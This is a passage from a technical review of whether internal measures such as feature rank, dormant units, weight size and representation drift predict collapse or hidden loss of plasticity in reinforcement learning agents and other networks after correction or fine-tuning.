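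Experiments with soft actor-critic agents in *AltNet* offer some evidence that warning signs can appear before returns fall. *AltNet* reports that as training went on, the agents' weights grew, more units became dormant and the features became less varied, while returns at first looked stable. The experiments don't show how often agents with these changes go on to do well.

The value network's feature rank was a poor indicator of the policy network's condition. In most of the PPO experiments, it fell sharply only after performance had declined. Moalla and colleagues link this to a failing policy earning fewer rewards, which leaves the value network with less to distinguish. The exception was Gravitar, a game where rewards are rare from the start. There, the value network's rank collapsed before the policy network's.

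Which network matters more may depend on the algorithm. Bordne and Biedenkapp cite earlier research suggesting that in soft actor-critic, preserving the plasticity of the value network matters more than preserving that of the policy network. An engineer checking a corrected agent would do better to measure both networks than to infer the condition of one from the other.

She should also measure them on fixed reference states. Moalla's team computed rank on the states each agent was visiting at the time, so a shift to less varied states could explain some of the gradual decline, but not a layer in which all the units have died.

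### Why PPO's safeguard failed

PPO has a built-in limit, called clipping, on how far the policy can move during each batch. For an action that turned out well, the algorithm divides the action's new probability by its probability when the agent collected the batch. Once this ratio passes 1 + ε, that example stops contributing to the update. The experiments used an ε of 0.1 for Atari and 0.2 for the robots. Clipping should prevent sudden damage, so Moalla and colleagues asked why it had not.

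Clipping stops a state's own examples from pushing that state's probabilities too far, but it doesn't limit how much updates for other states change them. An update for one state has little effect on another when their features point in different directions. But if only one unit is still active, every state's features lie along a single line, so each update affects all of them.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, and its one live unit has an activation of 1 in state x and 2 in state y. The probability of the better action is

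1 / (1 + e^(−dφ))

where φ is the activation and d is the difference between the two actions' output weights. At the start d is 0, so both probabilities are 0.5. With ε = 0.2, clipping should stop each at 0.6.

Training raises d. When d reaches 0.20, the probability in state y has reached 0.6, and examples from y stop contributing. The probability in state x is only 0.55, so examples from x keep raising d until it reaches 0.41. At that point the probability in x is at its limit of 0.6, but the probability in y has risen to 0.69, well past the same limit. If the activation in y were −1 instead of 2, the same updates would lower its probability to 0.4, even though the action was good there too.

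The experiments showed the same pattern on a larger scale. Moalla and colleagues compared how far the ratios fell below the lower limit, 1 − ε, with the state of the network. In Phoenix, the ratios fell much further when the rank was very low, when nearly all units were dead or when the norm was very high. They found no significant correlation when the rank was high and the norm was low. For Atari games, they place the dividing line at roughly single-digit ranks in a layer of 512 units.

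Moalla and colleagues describe a feedback between falling feature rank and failing clipping that holds mainly around the collapse, not throughout training. A fall in rank from 200 to 100 after a correction would therefore be little guide to whether clipping still worked. Below about 10, further training with PPO could be dangerous, because clipping would be weakest when the network was already close to losing its ability to tell states apart. Updates that escape the clipping limit can then damage the features further.

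### Penalising changes in the features

To test whether deteriorating features contributed to the collapse, Moalla and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

average over states of ‖h(s) − h₀(s)‖²

Here h(s) is the vector of pre-activations in the policy network's last hidden layer, and h₀(s) is that vector as it was when the agent collected the current batch. The term penalises representation drift within each batch, much as clipping is supposed to limit changes in the action probabilities. Small changes can still accumulate over many batches, because the term does not tie the network to its original state. The researchers call the method proximal feature optimization.

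Agents trained with the penalty no longer collapsed in the games Phoenix and NameThisGame. Each comparison covered 15 runs, five for each number of passes. The pre-activation norm, the number of dead units and the capacity loss all fell, the rank rose, and the action probabilities stayed closer to their limits. The best scores also rose slightly, although the researchers had not tuned the strength of the penalty.

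This result comes from an intervention, so it supports the view that uncontrolled changes in the features contribute to collapse more strongly than a correlation would. It does not show that low rank in particular is the cause, because the penalty changed the norm, the rank and the number of dead units together. The penalty also indirectly constrains the policy's outputs, because the last layer computes the action probabilities from the same features.

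Two further interventions suggest that raising the rank is neither sufficient nor always necessary to prevent collapse. In one, the researchers changed the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates, so that it retained less information from earlier batches. On the Atari games, this lowered the norm and raised the rank but did not prevent collapse.

When the policy and value networks shared all their hidden layers, the effect differed between games. In games with frequent rewards, the highest feature ranks fell and the lowest rose, so most agents ended with a low but workable rank, and some scored better than before. In Gravitar, where rewards are scarce, the shared network collapsed completely. To check whether scarce rewards were responsible, the researchers randomly hid 90% of the rewards in Phoenix, and sharing layers became harmful there too.

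All these agents were small networks without normalisation layers, weight decay or memory. Each was learning a single task from scratch, and none had been corrected. Correcting an agent with further PPO training could set off the same process, particularly if the training makes many passes over a small batch of repair data, but Moalla and colleagues did not test this.

### Rank and performance in offline learning

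Gulcehre and colleagues found that the link between rank and performance depends heavily on which agents a researcher compares. They trained value networks on fixed datasets from several environments, including Atari games, and measured each agent's rank and return. Among agents with one algorithm, one small batch size and a few learning rates, higher rank went with higher return. When they included more algorithms and a wider range of settings, the relation disappeared and almost reversed. Some agents with collapsed ranks matched the best scores from the narrower comparison, and some with high ranks performed badly.

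The type of unit accounted for part of the difference. In 256 configurations on two games, Asterix and Gravitar, rank and return were strongly correlated for ReLU networks but not for tanh networks. In Gravitar, ReLU networks with above-median rank scored 1.15 higher on a normalised scale than those below the median, while the gap for tanh networks was 0.19. Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the rank by about 67 on average, so a comparison that mixed the two types would mostly reflect the choice of unit.

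This problem is smaller for a corrected agent, which normally keeps its architecture. But a correction may use a new learning rate, which also affects rank. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth lowered the final rank by about 54. Two corrections could therefore produce very different ranks even if neither damaged the agent.

Whether a low rank is a warning also depends on when it occurs. Gulcehre and colleagues divide the training of ReLU value networks into three phases. In the first, the rank drops to a small number, sometimes a single digit, within a few updates, and the agent learns simple behaviour. This early drop is harmless. The rank then climbs as the agent learns more complex behaviour and earns higher returns. In some runs a third phase follows, in which many units die, the rank falls again and performance often collapses.

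Two agents could both have a low rank after the same number of updates, one because its very low learning rate has kept it in the first phase and the other because its high learning rate has already brought it to the third. A single rank measurement cannot distinguish them, but a record of the rank over time or a count of dead units would help. A steep fall is easier to interpret in an agent that worked well before its correction, because that agent should have left the first phase long ago.

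Even in the first phase, Gulcehre and colleagues found cases where performance rose as rank fell, possibly because the network was learning to ignore irrelevant details. They also report that their value-based agents withstood random disturbances better than agents trained by imitation, which had higher ranks. A correction that made a robot arm ignore the colour of the table might lower its network's feature rank and improve its performance.

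### Tests of which indicator predicts best

Lyle's thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), reports that feature rank often correlated with a network's plasticity, meaning its ability to fit new targets. But in some cases rank rose while the network became worse at fitting certain kinds of target, such as the outputs of random networks. The thesis suggests that training can make a network better suited to some functions and less suited to others. If so, no single number can describe a network's plasticity for every future task.

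Later experiments have found similar exceptions for other indicators. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) summarises 2023 work by Lyle and others in which weight size, dead units and feature rank correlated inconsistently with plasticity across settings. It also cites a 2024 study by Lewandowski and colleagues that constructed cases where each of several common indicators was misleading.

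Wang and colleagues then proved that high rank cannot guarantee further learning. One of their examples is a small ReLU network with n possible inputs and a feature rank of n − 2. With 100 inputs, the rank is 98, close to the maximum. But the new task requires a change in exactly the directions the features don't cover, so gradient descent makes no progress at any learning rate, however long it runs. A wide enough network with random hidden weights would very probably remove most of the error in one step. A robot arm's network might likewise distinguish nearly all states, but not the only two that a new job requires it to treat differently.

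These examples are deliberately artificial, so Wang and colleagues also measured how well several indicators ranked real checkpoints. They trained networks on long sequences of changing tasks until plasticity declined, saving checkpoints as they went. They then trained each checkpoint on new tasks and recorded the proportion of the initial error that this training removed. For every pair of checkpoints, they asked whether the one with the higher indicator value had also improved more. Guessing would be right about half the time. The table gives the results after 100 training steps.

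| Indicator | Regression task | Recognising scrambled digits |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization readiness, the measure Wang and colleagues propose | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Feature rank, entropy version | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Feature rank at the 99% level | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Number of directions in which the error curves | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Share of active units | 0.68 | 0.39 |

Feature rank ordered well over four-fifths of pairs correctly on the digits. On the regression task, which used networks with only five units per layer, it was wrong or undecided in about three pairs out of ten. The share of active units did worse than guessing on the digits. Wang's group counted ties as errors, which may have lowered the scores of indicators that take only a few values. But ties don't explain the weak result for the entropy version of rank on the regression task.

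Their own indicator uses the gradient on the new task. It multiplies two quantities:

(‖g‖² / L) × (‖g‖² / average ‖ĝ‖²)

Here L is the current error, g is the gradient computed on all the data, and ĝ is the gradient from a small batch. The left-hand factor is large when the learning signal is strong relative to the remaining error. The right-hand factor is close to 1 when the gradients from small batches point in similar directions, and close to 0 when noise overwhelms the signal. Wang and colleagues prove that a high value guarantees some improvement in a single training step, provided the error surface is smooth and the learning rate is suitable.

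Reinforcement learning experiments from the last two years also cast doubt on activation-based indicators. *Measure gradients, not activations!* (2025) examined an agent whose network had layer normalisation and skip connections. Counting dormant units failed to identify units that had lost their ability to learn, and resetting the dormant units did not restore the agent's learning. Many recent agents have normalisation layers, but the agents in which Moalla and colleagues observed rank collapse did not.

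Feature rank was misleading in *PRIME* (2026), a study of simulated drones that provide emergency communications. Agents trained with a multi-agent form of PPO had a rank of about 9 to 10, and 40% to 45% of their units were dormant. Agents whose networks were periodically reset had a rank of about 7, and only 10% to 18% of their units were dormant. The agents with higher rank did not have better policies, and *PRIME* attributes their higher rank to noisy activations in nearly silent units. The share of dormant units was not a reliable warning either. A variant of the reset method had almost the same share as the full method, but its return dropped abruptly partway through training.

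Weight size has a different weakness as a warning. Weight decay steadily shrinks weights, and in dormant units no gradient opposes it. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) points out that small weights can then mean that much of the network has stopped working, although researchers often treat large weights as the danger sign.

Evidence still supports some of these measures. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that large, densely connected agents developed more dormant units in the value network and much weaker gradients late in training. Networks with most of their connections removed kept stronger gradients and avoided the problems that came with size. Measuring gradients alongside activations therefore seems better supported than measuring rank or dormancy alone.

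Wang and colleagues' indicator would be harder to use on a corrected agent than in their experiments, because it requires examples of the task the agent will learn next. An engineer who knows that a robot arm will have to open sliding doors could collect examples and calculate the indicator, or train a copy of the agent on them. If she does not know the next task, she can still measure feature rank or run the capacity-loss test on random targets, but neither would show how well the agent will learn that task. Wang and colleagues tested only supervised learning, where the correct answers are fixed, and left reinforcement learning to future work.

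## Experiments in which damage appears only after conditions change

The agents that collapsed in mid-training failed at the task they were practising, but other damage can stay hidden until conditions change. To study this hidden damage, researchers treat networks in different ways, confirm that they perform about equally well on familiar data, and then give them new data or further training.

### A lasting effect of temporary training data

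Early in training, a clumsy robot arm reaches only states near its starting position, and its inaccurate value network misdirects the policy network. Both problems fade as training continues, but Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) asked whether they leave permanent damage in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

The researchers began with an image classifier because interfering with an agent's training also changes how it explores. Each network made 2,500 passes through CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. At the start, the researchers either withheld most of the training images or gave all of them wrong labels. They gradually undid the change over the first 1,000 passes. For the last 1,500, every network trained on the full, correct data.

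| What was wrong with the early data | Error on training images | Error on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels, redrawn at every pass | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels that stayed the same until corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Missing images | 0.18% | 23.4% |

Accuracy on the training images was almost the same for all four networks, but missing images early in training raised the error on new images by more than half. The long period of good data did not repair the damage. An ordinary set of held-out images showed the damage immediately, so only someone who tested the network on its training data would have missed it. Testing an agent only in the environments where it trained would be the equivalent mistake.

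Igl and colleagues suggest that a network that already has moderately useful features keeps using them instead of learning better ones. To test this, they trained networks for 700 passes on data with a fixed proportion of faults and then for 800 passes on correct data. At the changeover, they froze a copy of the hidden layers and trained a new linear output layer on the correct data. This retrained probe measured how useful the features from the first stage were.

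Networks whose probes scored only about 30% ended up nearly as accurate as undamaged ones, while those whose probes scored around 60% ended up markedly worse. The early features did the most harm when they were good enough to keep but too poor to generalise well. The probe score, taken in advance, was therefore related to later harm, but an engineer who assumed that a lower score meant more harm would have ranked the networks wrongly.

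The networks with the poorest early features recovered well, which is further evidence against dead units as the main cause. After the second stage, the networks that generalised worst spread their activations over more directions than the others, probably because they needed many narrow features to tell the images apart. Their feature rank would therefore tend to be higher, whereas feature rank falls in agents that collapse.

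### Starting from old weights

This kind of harm can occur even when the labels are correct. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained networks on half of a set of images and then on the whole set, which is known as a warm start, and compared them with networks trained on the whole set from random weights. Both groups fitted the training images equally well, but with one common optimiser, an 18-layer network reached 74.4% accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 images after a warm start and 78.0% without one. On a harder set with 100 classes, the figures were 35.0% and 41.4%. The difference almost vanished on photographs of house numbers, and logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, showed no significant harm on any of the sets.

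Even a few passes over half the data lowered the final accuracy. The researchers tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size, and some warm-started networks caught up, but only after training for about as long as a fresh network. The final weights of the networks that caught up had little correlation with their starting weights. Across all the combinations, networks that stayed closer to their starting point tended to generalise worse. This comparison concerns weights instead of activations, but a large change was clearly a good sign here.

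Ash and Adams found a simple remedy. Before each new round of training, they replaced every weight θ with

λθ + noise

where λ is between 0 and 1. Smaller values of λ tended to improve held-out accuracy, at the cost of longer training. In a ReLU network without constant bias terms or normalisation layers, shrinking the weights only rescales each layer's activations, so the network's preferred answers stay the same and CKA with the original is exactly 1. Neither would reveal that the shrunken network learns differently. Most of the experiments used networks with normalisation, so this exact result is theoretical for them.

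### Agents on unseen levels

Igl and colleagues tested agents indirectly. If early training damages an agent's hidden layers, then copying its behaviour into a fresh network should help, because the copy never learns from the early data. They first tried this with the damaged image classifiers. They trained fresh networks only on the labels that the damaged ones gave to the training images, and the fresh networks recovered the lost accuracy on new images. This recovery is less surprising given that the damaged networks labelled about 99.8% of the training images correctly.

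Their method for agents, Iterated Relearning (ITER), repeats four steps:

1. Train the policy and value networks as usual, here with PPO.
2. Create new networks with random weights.
3. Train the new networks to match the old ones' action probabilities and value estimates on the states the agent visits. Reduce the weight on matching to zero over this period, while also training the new networks on the task's rewards.
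4. Replace the old networks with the new ones and return to the first step.

In tests of ITER, agents practised on 500 levels of each of six games from ProcGen, a benchmark that generates its levels at random, and then played levels they had never seen. Averaged over the six games, ITER raised scores on the unseen levels, both with PPO alone and with PPO plus a method designed to improve generalisation. Climber is the closest parallel to the image experiment, because ITER raised scores there only on the unseen levels. In BigFish, scores rose on both kinds of level, so the agents may simply have learned the game better.

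ITER also helped in Multiroom, where the agent crosses one to four rooms to reach a goal. Over 12 runs, its advantage was larger in layouts with more rooms. The training and test layouts came from the same enormous set, so this result is better evidence about learning speed than about hidden damage. Igl's group published the agents' scores as curves and took no internal measurements, so neither benchmark can show whether drift would have predicted anything.

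The success of copying an agent into a fresh network is also limited evidence of damage, because copying may improve an undamaged agent too. Earlier research on image classifiers found that copying a network into a fresh, identical one can improve accuracy even when the training data never changed. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) say that attributing the benefit of copying to changing data lacks a solid theoretical justification. They prove, under strict assumptions, that a copied policy generalises better when engineers average several copies and make them from more varied states. In one of their tasks, a simulated arm practises with its shoulder in four positions around a target and must then reach the target from any angle. Averaged copies made from varied data did significantly better than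 the original agent.

### Fine-tuning that distorts features

Ordinary held-out tests can miss damage that appears only on a different kind of data. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) adapted a pre-trained image network to a new task either by fine-tuning all the weights or by freezing the hidden layers and training only a new output layer. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on new images of the familiar kind (an average of 85.1% against 82.9%) but less accurate on images of a different kind (59.3% against 66.2%).

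A small invented network illustrates how this happens. It computes one feature, x₁ + x₂, and multiplies it by an output weight of 1, but the correct output is 4x₁ + 4x₂. In all the fine-tuning data, x₂ is zero. Training only the output weight raises it to 4, which makes the output correct for every input. Training all the weights in small steps raises the output weight and the feature's weight on x₁ together until both are 2. The output on the fine-tuning data is then 4x₁, which is correct. But the feature's weight on x₂ is still 1, because x₂ was always zero during training, so when x₂ is not zero, the network adds 2x₂ instead of 4x₂.

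The network's activations have changed most on the states where it still works, and not at all on the states where it fails, which are those where only x₂ varies. CKA between the old and new feature is 1 on states where only x₁ varies and on states where only x₂ varies, but 0.9 on states where both vary independently and by the same amount. Scoring each group of reference states separately helps engineers find a local loss but would miss this distortion, so they also need a pooled score.

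Kumar and colleagues proved that two-layer linear networks behave in this way when the original features are good and the new data varies in directions absent from the training data. The distortion is severe when the output layer starts with random weights, because the features change while that layer is still learning. Training the output layer alone first, then all the weights, greatly reduced the distortion. The next table compares the three methods on Living-17, which involves recognising types of animal. The familiar images might show black bears and sloth bears, and the unfamiliar ones brown bears and polar bears. Feature change is the average distance between an image's activations before and after training.

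| Weights trained | Feature change, familiar images | Accuracy, familiar images | Accuracy, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 0 | 96.5% | 82.2% |
| Output layer first, then all | 0.0011 | 97.8% | 82.6% |
| All from the start | 0.0188 | 97.1% | 77.8% |

The third network's features changed about 17 times as much as the second's, which would have singled it out even though its accuracy on familiar images would not have. An engineer could have measured that change without collecting any unfamiliar images. This is one of the most favourable results for the claim that drift can warn of latent damage, although it compares only three methods on one task.

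The ranking also reversed under other conditions. When the new images were very similar to the old ones, full fine-tuning reached 92.3%, while training only the output layer, which leaves the features unchanged, reached 82.7%. Full fine-tuning also did better on unfamiliar animals, by 71% to 66%, when the researchers started from a network with poorer features. Drift from the original features does harm only if those features suit the later conditions, and an agent that needs correcting may have faulty features. A correction also usually keeps the agent's trained output layer, so it should distort the features less than fine-tuning with a new, random output layer.

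Recent studies of robot policies found that limiting how fine-tuning changes a network can improve or harm performance. Many of these policies begin as networks trained on images and text, which engineers then fine-tune to produce actions. Kachaev (2025), in *Don't Blind Your VLA*, probed the hidden layers of such models and found that plain fine-tuning degraded their representations of images. Keeping those representations aligned during training improved performance in unfamiliar conditions. *MAPS* (2025) reports that freezing the part of a robot policy that processes images generally improved performance, but freezing the part that processes language reduced success on one benchmark almost to zero.

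*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) found the opposite for images. Freezing the pre-trained image layers cut average success on a set of simulated manipulation tasks from 97.0% to 77.2%, no better than training those layers from random weights. The fine-tuned features held far more of the detail needed for choosing actions than the frozen ones did, with a probe R² of 0.81 against 0.24. The two frozen-image results come from different models, and success fell on the tasks the policies had trained for. Together they show that an engineer cannot tell from the amount of drift alone whether a robot's representations have got worse or better.

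Probing a model's original features is not a reliable substitute for fully training the model and testing it. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026) reports a large gap between how well frozen features worked for choosing actions and how well the same models performed after full training.

### Restoring the ability to learn

In all these cases, someone with the right test data could have found the damage by running the network as it was. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, produced pairs of agents that no such test can tell apart. At a chosen moment they replaced the last layers of a value network, h, with

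h(x) + n₁(x) − n₂(x)

Here n₁ and n₂ are two identical copies of a fresh network with random weights, and x is the output of the earlier layers. The copies cancel, so the agent's value estimates do not change at first. From then on, h and n₂ stay fixed and n₁ learns. Training can change as many weights as before, but those in n₁ are new.

The researchers applied this to agents that chose actions from value estimates in 57 Atari games. In Phoenix, an agent that had stopped improving went on to double its final return. Results varied widely across games.

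| Effect of the new weights on later scores | Number of games |
|---|---|
| Consistent improvement | 12 |
| Minor improvement | 18 |
| Negligible | 24 |
| Negative | 3 |

The counts are rough because each agent had only three runs and the researchers assigned the categories by looking at the curves. But the agents in each pair acted identically in every possible state at the moment of the change, and in some pairs they fared very differently afterwards. This is strong evidence that agents with identical behaviour can differ in their ability to learn. CKA would not have detected the difference in the old layers either, because their activations were also identical at that moment.

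A stalled agent has not necessarily lost plasticity. In Assault, the new weights made no useful difference. Nikishin and colleagues noticed that enemies begin to come from the sides at around 2,800 points, so the agent has to use actions that were irrelevant until then, and it probably failed to explore them. Loss of plasticity and poor exploration may be hard to separate in other agents, since Grieco and colleagues report that the amount of random variation in a PPO agent's actions affects the loss of plasticity.

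Nikishin's group also tried using an internal measure to time the addition of new weights, adding them once the overall size of the network's weights reached three times its starting value. On Enduro, where new weights consistently helped, the network could reach that point after 20 million frames of play. On Robotank, where they did slight harm, it could take more than 200 million. These two games fit the idea that weight growth is a warning sign. Across all the games, however, the rule did no better than adding new weights at a fixed time. Penalising large weights during training left the overall score almost unchanged, so weight growth is unlikely to be the whole cause.

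Huang, Qing and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test in agents, in *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies on a fixed set of recordings for a task where a simulated robot navigates a maze, for 250,000, 500,000, one million or two million steps, and then let the agents practise live. All four groups scored similarly before live practice, but longer training left a smaller share of the policy network's units active. The groups with fewer active units then improved less in live practice, and those trained for one or two million steps hardly improved at all.

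This 20-run experiment meets most of the requirements for testing the warning claim. Performance was about equal when the researchers measured the networks, before the change, and the measurement was related to later improvement. But the number of training steps would have ranked the four groups just as well, and longer training also changed the value networks. The share of active units describes one checkpoint rather than drift between two, and on one task in the work by Wang's group, it predicted learning less accurately than guessing.

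Huang and colleagues then tried to restore plasticity by copying the policy into a fresh network while holding a random selection of the new network's units at their initial values. They kept the old value networks. With one training method, the total score over 16 tasks after live practice rose from 826 to 1,119, although a quarter of that gain came from a single puzzle. With another, the total rose from 831 to 1,000, but scores fell on three tasks, in one case from 65 to 51. Since the value networks were the same, the improvement suggests that the condition of the policy network had been limiting later learning. Engineers who repair an agent with many passes over a small, fixed set of examples could plausibly cause the same loss of plasticity.

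### Whether ordinary tests would have been enough

The experiments give better evidence that latent damage exists than that an internal measure predicts it.

| Experiment | Performance before the change | What revealed the difference | Internal measure beforehand | Did it rank networks by later harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igl and colleagues, images | Equal on training images | New images | Retrained probe | Not in order: middling scores went with the worst results |
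| Igl and colleagues, Climber | Similar on practice levels | Unseen levels | None | Not tested |
| Ash and Adams | Equal on training images | New images | None, but they compared weights afterwards | Networks that changed more did better |
| Kumar and colleagues | Similar on new images of the familiar kind | Images of a different kind | Feature change | Yes on Living-17, but the order reversed elsewhere |
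| Nikishin and colleagues | Identical outputs | Further training | Size of the weights | It fitted two games and had no advantage overall |
| Huang and colleagues | Similar scores | Live practice | Share of active units | Yes on one task, as did the number of training steps |

Testing on held-out data would have been enough to reveal the damage in the warm-started networks and in those first trained on faulty data. Such testing takes few resources, and its results are much easier to interpret than a probe score. Testing on unseen levels does the same for a game-playing agent. The behavioural scores B, which drift has to outperform as a warning of damage, should include these tests.

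Distorted features are harder to catch, because engineers need examples of the conditions the agent will face later. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) compares three ways of training a robot to pick up and place objects. All three had similar success rates in familiar conditions. When the objects or the arm's starting position were unfamiliar, the policy trained only on real demonstrations did much worse, while the policy also trained by reinforcement learning in simulation declined the least. These changes were enough to reveal the difference, but measuring drift would be most useful where engineers cannot list the likely changes or afford to reproduce them.

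The alternative to an internal measure of lost plasticity is to train a copy of the agent further and see whether it improves. Nikishin's and Huang's groups both ultimately relied on this test. It takes a lot of compute and may be unsafe for a physical robot, so a reliable internal measure would help more here than anywhere else.

A behavioural test can also find a failure that a probe for lost knowledge would miss. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), a language model had learned separate policies for two sets of prompts that contained the same underlying questions. Reinforcement learning on one set raised accuracy on that set, while accuracy on the other fell to 0%. The model's probability of selecting the rewarded policy rose towards 1, and the paper attributes the failure to this change rather than to lost ability. A retrained probe might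 therefore still find the answers in the model's activations, while a short test on the other set would show that the model had stopped giving them.

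## Other networks: whether behaviour or representation changes first

Drift can warn of damage only if it appears before behaviour gets worse, but studies of agents seldom recorded which came first. Most of the evidence on lead time comes from studies of language and image models, several of which timed both changes. Unlike the agents, these models did not learn by trial and error, and the main timing studies are preprints from 2026.

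### A grammar with half its rules removed

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, used an artificial grammar so that they would know exactly what a network had to represent. Each sequence starts as one hidden symbol. Rules replace each symbol with a pair of symbols, and after four rounds the sequence has 16 visible symbols. In the main experiment, every symbol had six possible expansions, called synonyms. No pair could come from more than one symbol, so a network that has learned the rules can work out the hidden symbols behind any sequence.

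Luo and colleagues trained transformers with 12.6 million weights for a million steps to predict the next visible symbol. They then fine-tuned the networks for up to ten million steps on sequences that used only three of the six expansions. The deleted rules stopped appearing in the data, but there was no explicit penalty for using them. They repeated this with four networks, each trained on its own grammar.

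To measure behaviour, they let the networks write sequences and counted how often these used deleted rules. To measure the representation, they took a sequence x, swapped one expansion for a deleted synonym to get x′, and compared the activations after the last layer:

q = average of ĥ(x) · ĥ(x′) / d

Here ĥ is the vector of activations, standardised unit by unit, and d is the number of units. A value of q near 1 means the network treats the deleted expansion as equivalent to the permitted one. If the network began to treat them as different symbols, q would fall to a much lower reference value.

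They also checked whether the network could still use the deleted rules to interpret its input. In this test, the earlier part of each sequence used deleted rules, but the correct ending followed permitted ones. A network that could no longer interpret the deleted rules would predict the ending badly.

At the start of fine-tuning, about half the rules in the sequences the networks generated were deleted ones, but these soon almost disappeared. The score q stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more steps, and the networks could still predict endings from a context with deleted rules. Then q began to fall, and the predictions got worse at about the same time. Given the first half of a sequence written with deleted rules, the networks mostly continued it correctly for a long time, but late in fine-tuning their continuations often no longer fitted it.

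### Why the loss took so long

Luo and colleagues argue that the two changes have different causes. At first, the training data consistently push the network away from the deleted rules. Once the network stops using them, that push fades, and the remaining updates are mostly random with respect to those rules. This noise gradually moves the weights, much as Pashakhanloo and Koulakov described for a linear network.

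The learning rate η provides a way to test this explanation. The networks trained with Adam, an optimiser that keeps each update to a weight at roughly size η. After t updates in the same direction, a weight has moved about ηt, but after t updates in random directions it has moved only about η√t. Moving a distance c therefore takes about

c/η steps under a steady push, and (c/η)² steps under noise

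With the learning rate cut to a third, the network should take three times as long to stop using the deleted rules, and its representation of those rules should take nine times as long to decay. Runs at three learning rates, from 0.00003 to 0.0003, matched both predictions. Correcting a network at a lower learning rate would therefore widen the gap between the change in behaviour and the change in representation.

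In another test, the researchers altered the training loss so that it stopped lowering symbols' probabilities once they were very low. The use of deleted rules levelled off at a small value, but q fell on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression did not cause the representation to erode.

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. It takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to move the weights far from their original values, which is 100,000 steps when η is 0.0001 and λ is 0.1. When weight decay moved the weights this far sooner than noise would have, the networks lost the representation earlier. Pulling the weights towards their original values instead of towards zero delayed this, and a strong enough pull preserved the representation for the whole run. Neither method changed how quickly the networks stopped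 using the deleted rules.

Preventing drift may slow new learning, though. In *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions of Representation Change in Continual Learning*, a preprint on image classifiers, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) identified the directions in which activations moved during an early task and found that activations kept moving in those directions during later learning. Penalising this movement slowed the learning of new classes more than penalising movement in random directions, even when both penalties reduced drift by a similar amount. The effects on old classes were less consistent.

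### A test with two languages

Luo's team repeated the experiment with ordinary text. They trained a transformer with 34 million weights on documents that switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French almost disappeared from its output well before the 100th step.

To test whether the model still represented French, they compared its activations on normal sentences and on the same sentences with their words shuffled. A model that understands French should respond differently to the two. The activations stayed distinct at first and became much more alike only after about 100 steps.

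The researchers then returned copies of the model to mixed-language training. A copy that had trained on English alone for 100 steps recovered its French almost at once, but one that had done so for 1,000 steps took nearly as long as a model that had never seen French. The same pattern appeared when they kept French and dropped English, and when they used English and Turkish. Each result comes from a single fine-tuning run.

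The gap appeared less reliably in larger models. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two code-writing models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights, on Python files rewritten in one formatting style. They found a similar gap only in limited cases, which weakens their claim that it is a general feature of fine-tuning on natural language.

### Suppressed faults and lost abilities

These experiments make low drift harder to interpret after a correction. Suppose engineers fine-tune a robot arm until it stops using a grasp that crushes fragile objects, and its activations on the reference states hardly change. That is reassuring about its other skills, but the network may also have kept everything it needs for the bad grasp, in which case further training could soon bring the grasp back.

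If later updates do erode the representation of the old grasp, the arm may lose something useful, because it might have to take objects from another robot that still uses that grasp. The language models similarly had to read rules that they no longer used. A test of the arm's own grasping would not detect this loss.

Studies of image classifiers support the distinction between a network's behaviour and its internal representations. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) trained networks on several tasks in turn. After a network had learned a new task, they retrained linear probes on an old task's data. The probes showed much less forgetting than the networks' own answers did.

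*Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) describes a 2024 reply by Hess and others, who compared a continually trained network with an ensemble. They found that even forgetting that looked mild in absolute terms made it harder for the network to build up good representations over many tasks.

Unlearning can also leave information behind. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that several of the seven unlearning methods it tested cut an image classifier's accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, but a linear probe could still identify that class from the activations. The comparison included a retrained network as a baseline, which matters because a network may separate a class it never learned to name. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) repeats a warning by van de Ven and others that a successful probe does not by itself prove that knowledge of a task remains,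 so it adds a test that resets the classifier and measures how much performance can be recovered.

The grammar experiment is limited in what it can show about drift, because the score q compares two inputs at the same checkpoint, while measuring drift requires comparing the same input at two checkpoints. If fine-tuning rotated all the activations together, q could stay at 1 while a frozen probe failed. So the experiment shows that one piece of information outlasted the behaviour, but the activations may have drifted much earlier in other ways.

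Relearning also became slower before the researchers' internal measures changed. In one network, they restored the original grammar at different points in fine-tuning and counted the steps until the deleted rules returned to the output. Relearning took more steps when they restored the grammar later. This slowdown began while a linear probe could still identify the hidden symbols behind deleted expansions almost perfectly. The probe was refitted at each checkpoint using only permitted expansions, so its success shows that the network still represented deleted and permitted expansions in the same way.

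At first the loss was only partial, since the network relearned the three higher levels of rules faster than an untrained one. From the latest starting point, it kept that advantage only at the top level. Slower relearning would be welcome to an engineer who wanted the rules gone. But if the correction had accidentally suppressed a useful skill, that skill would have been getting harder to restore while the probe still gave no warning.

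### Falling uncertainty before collapse

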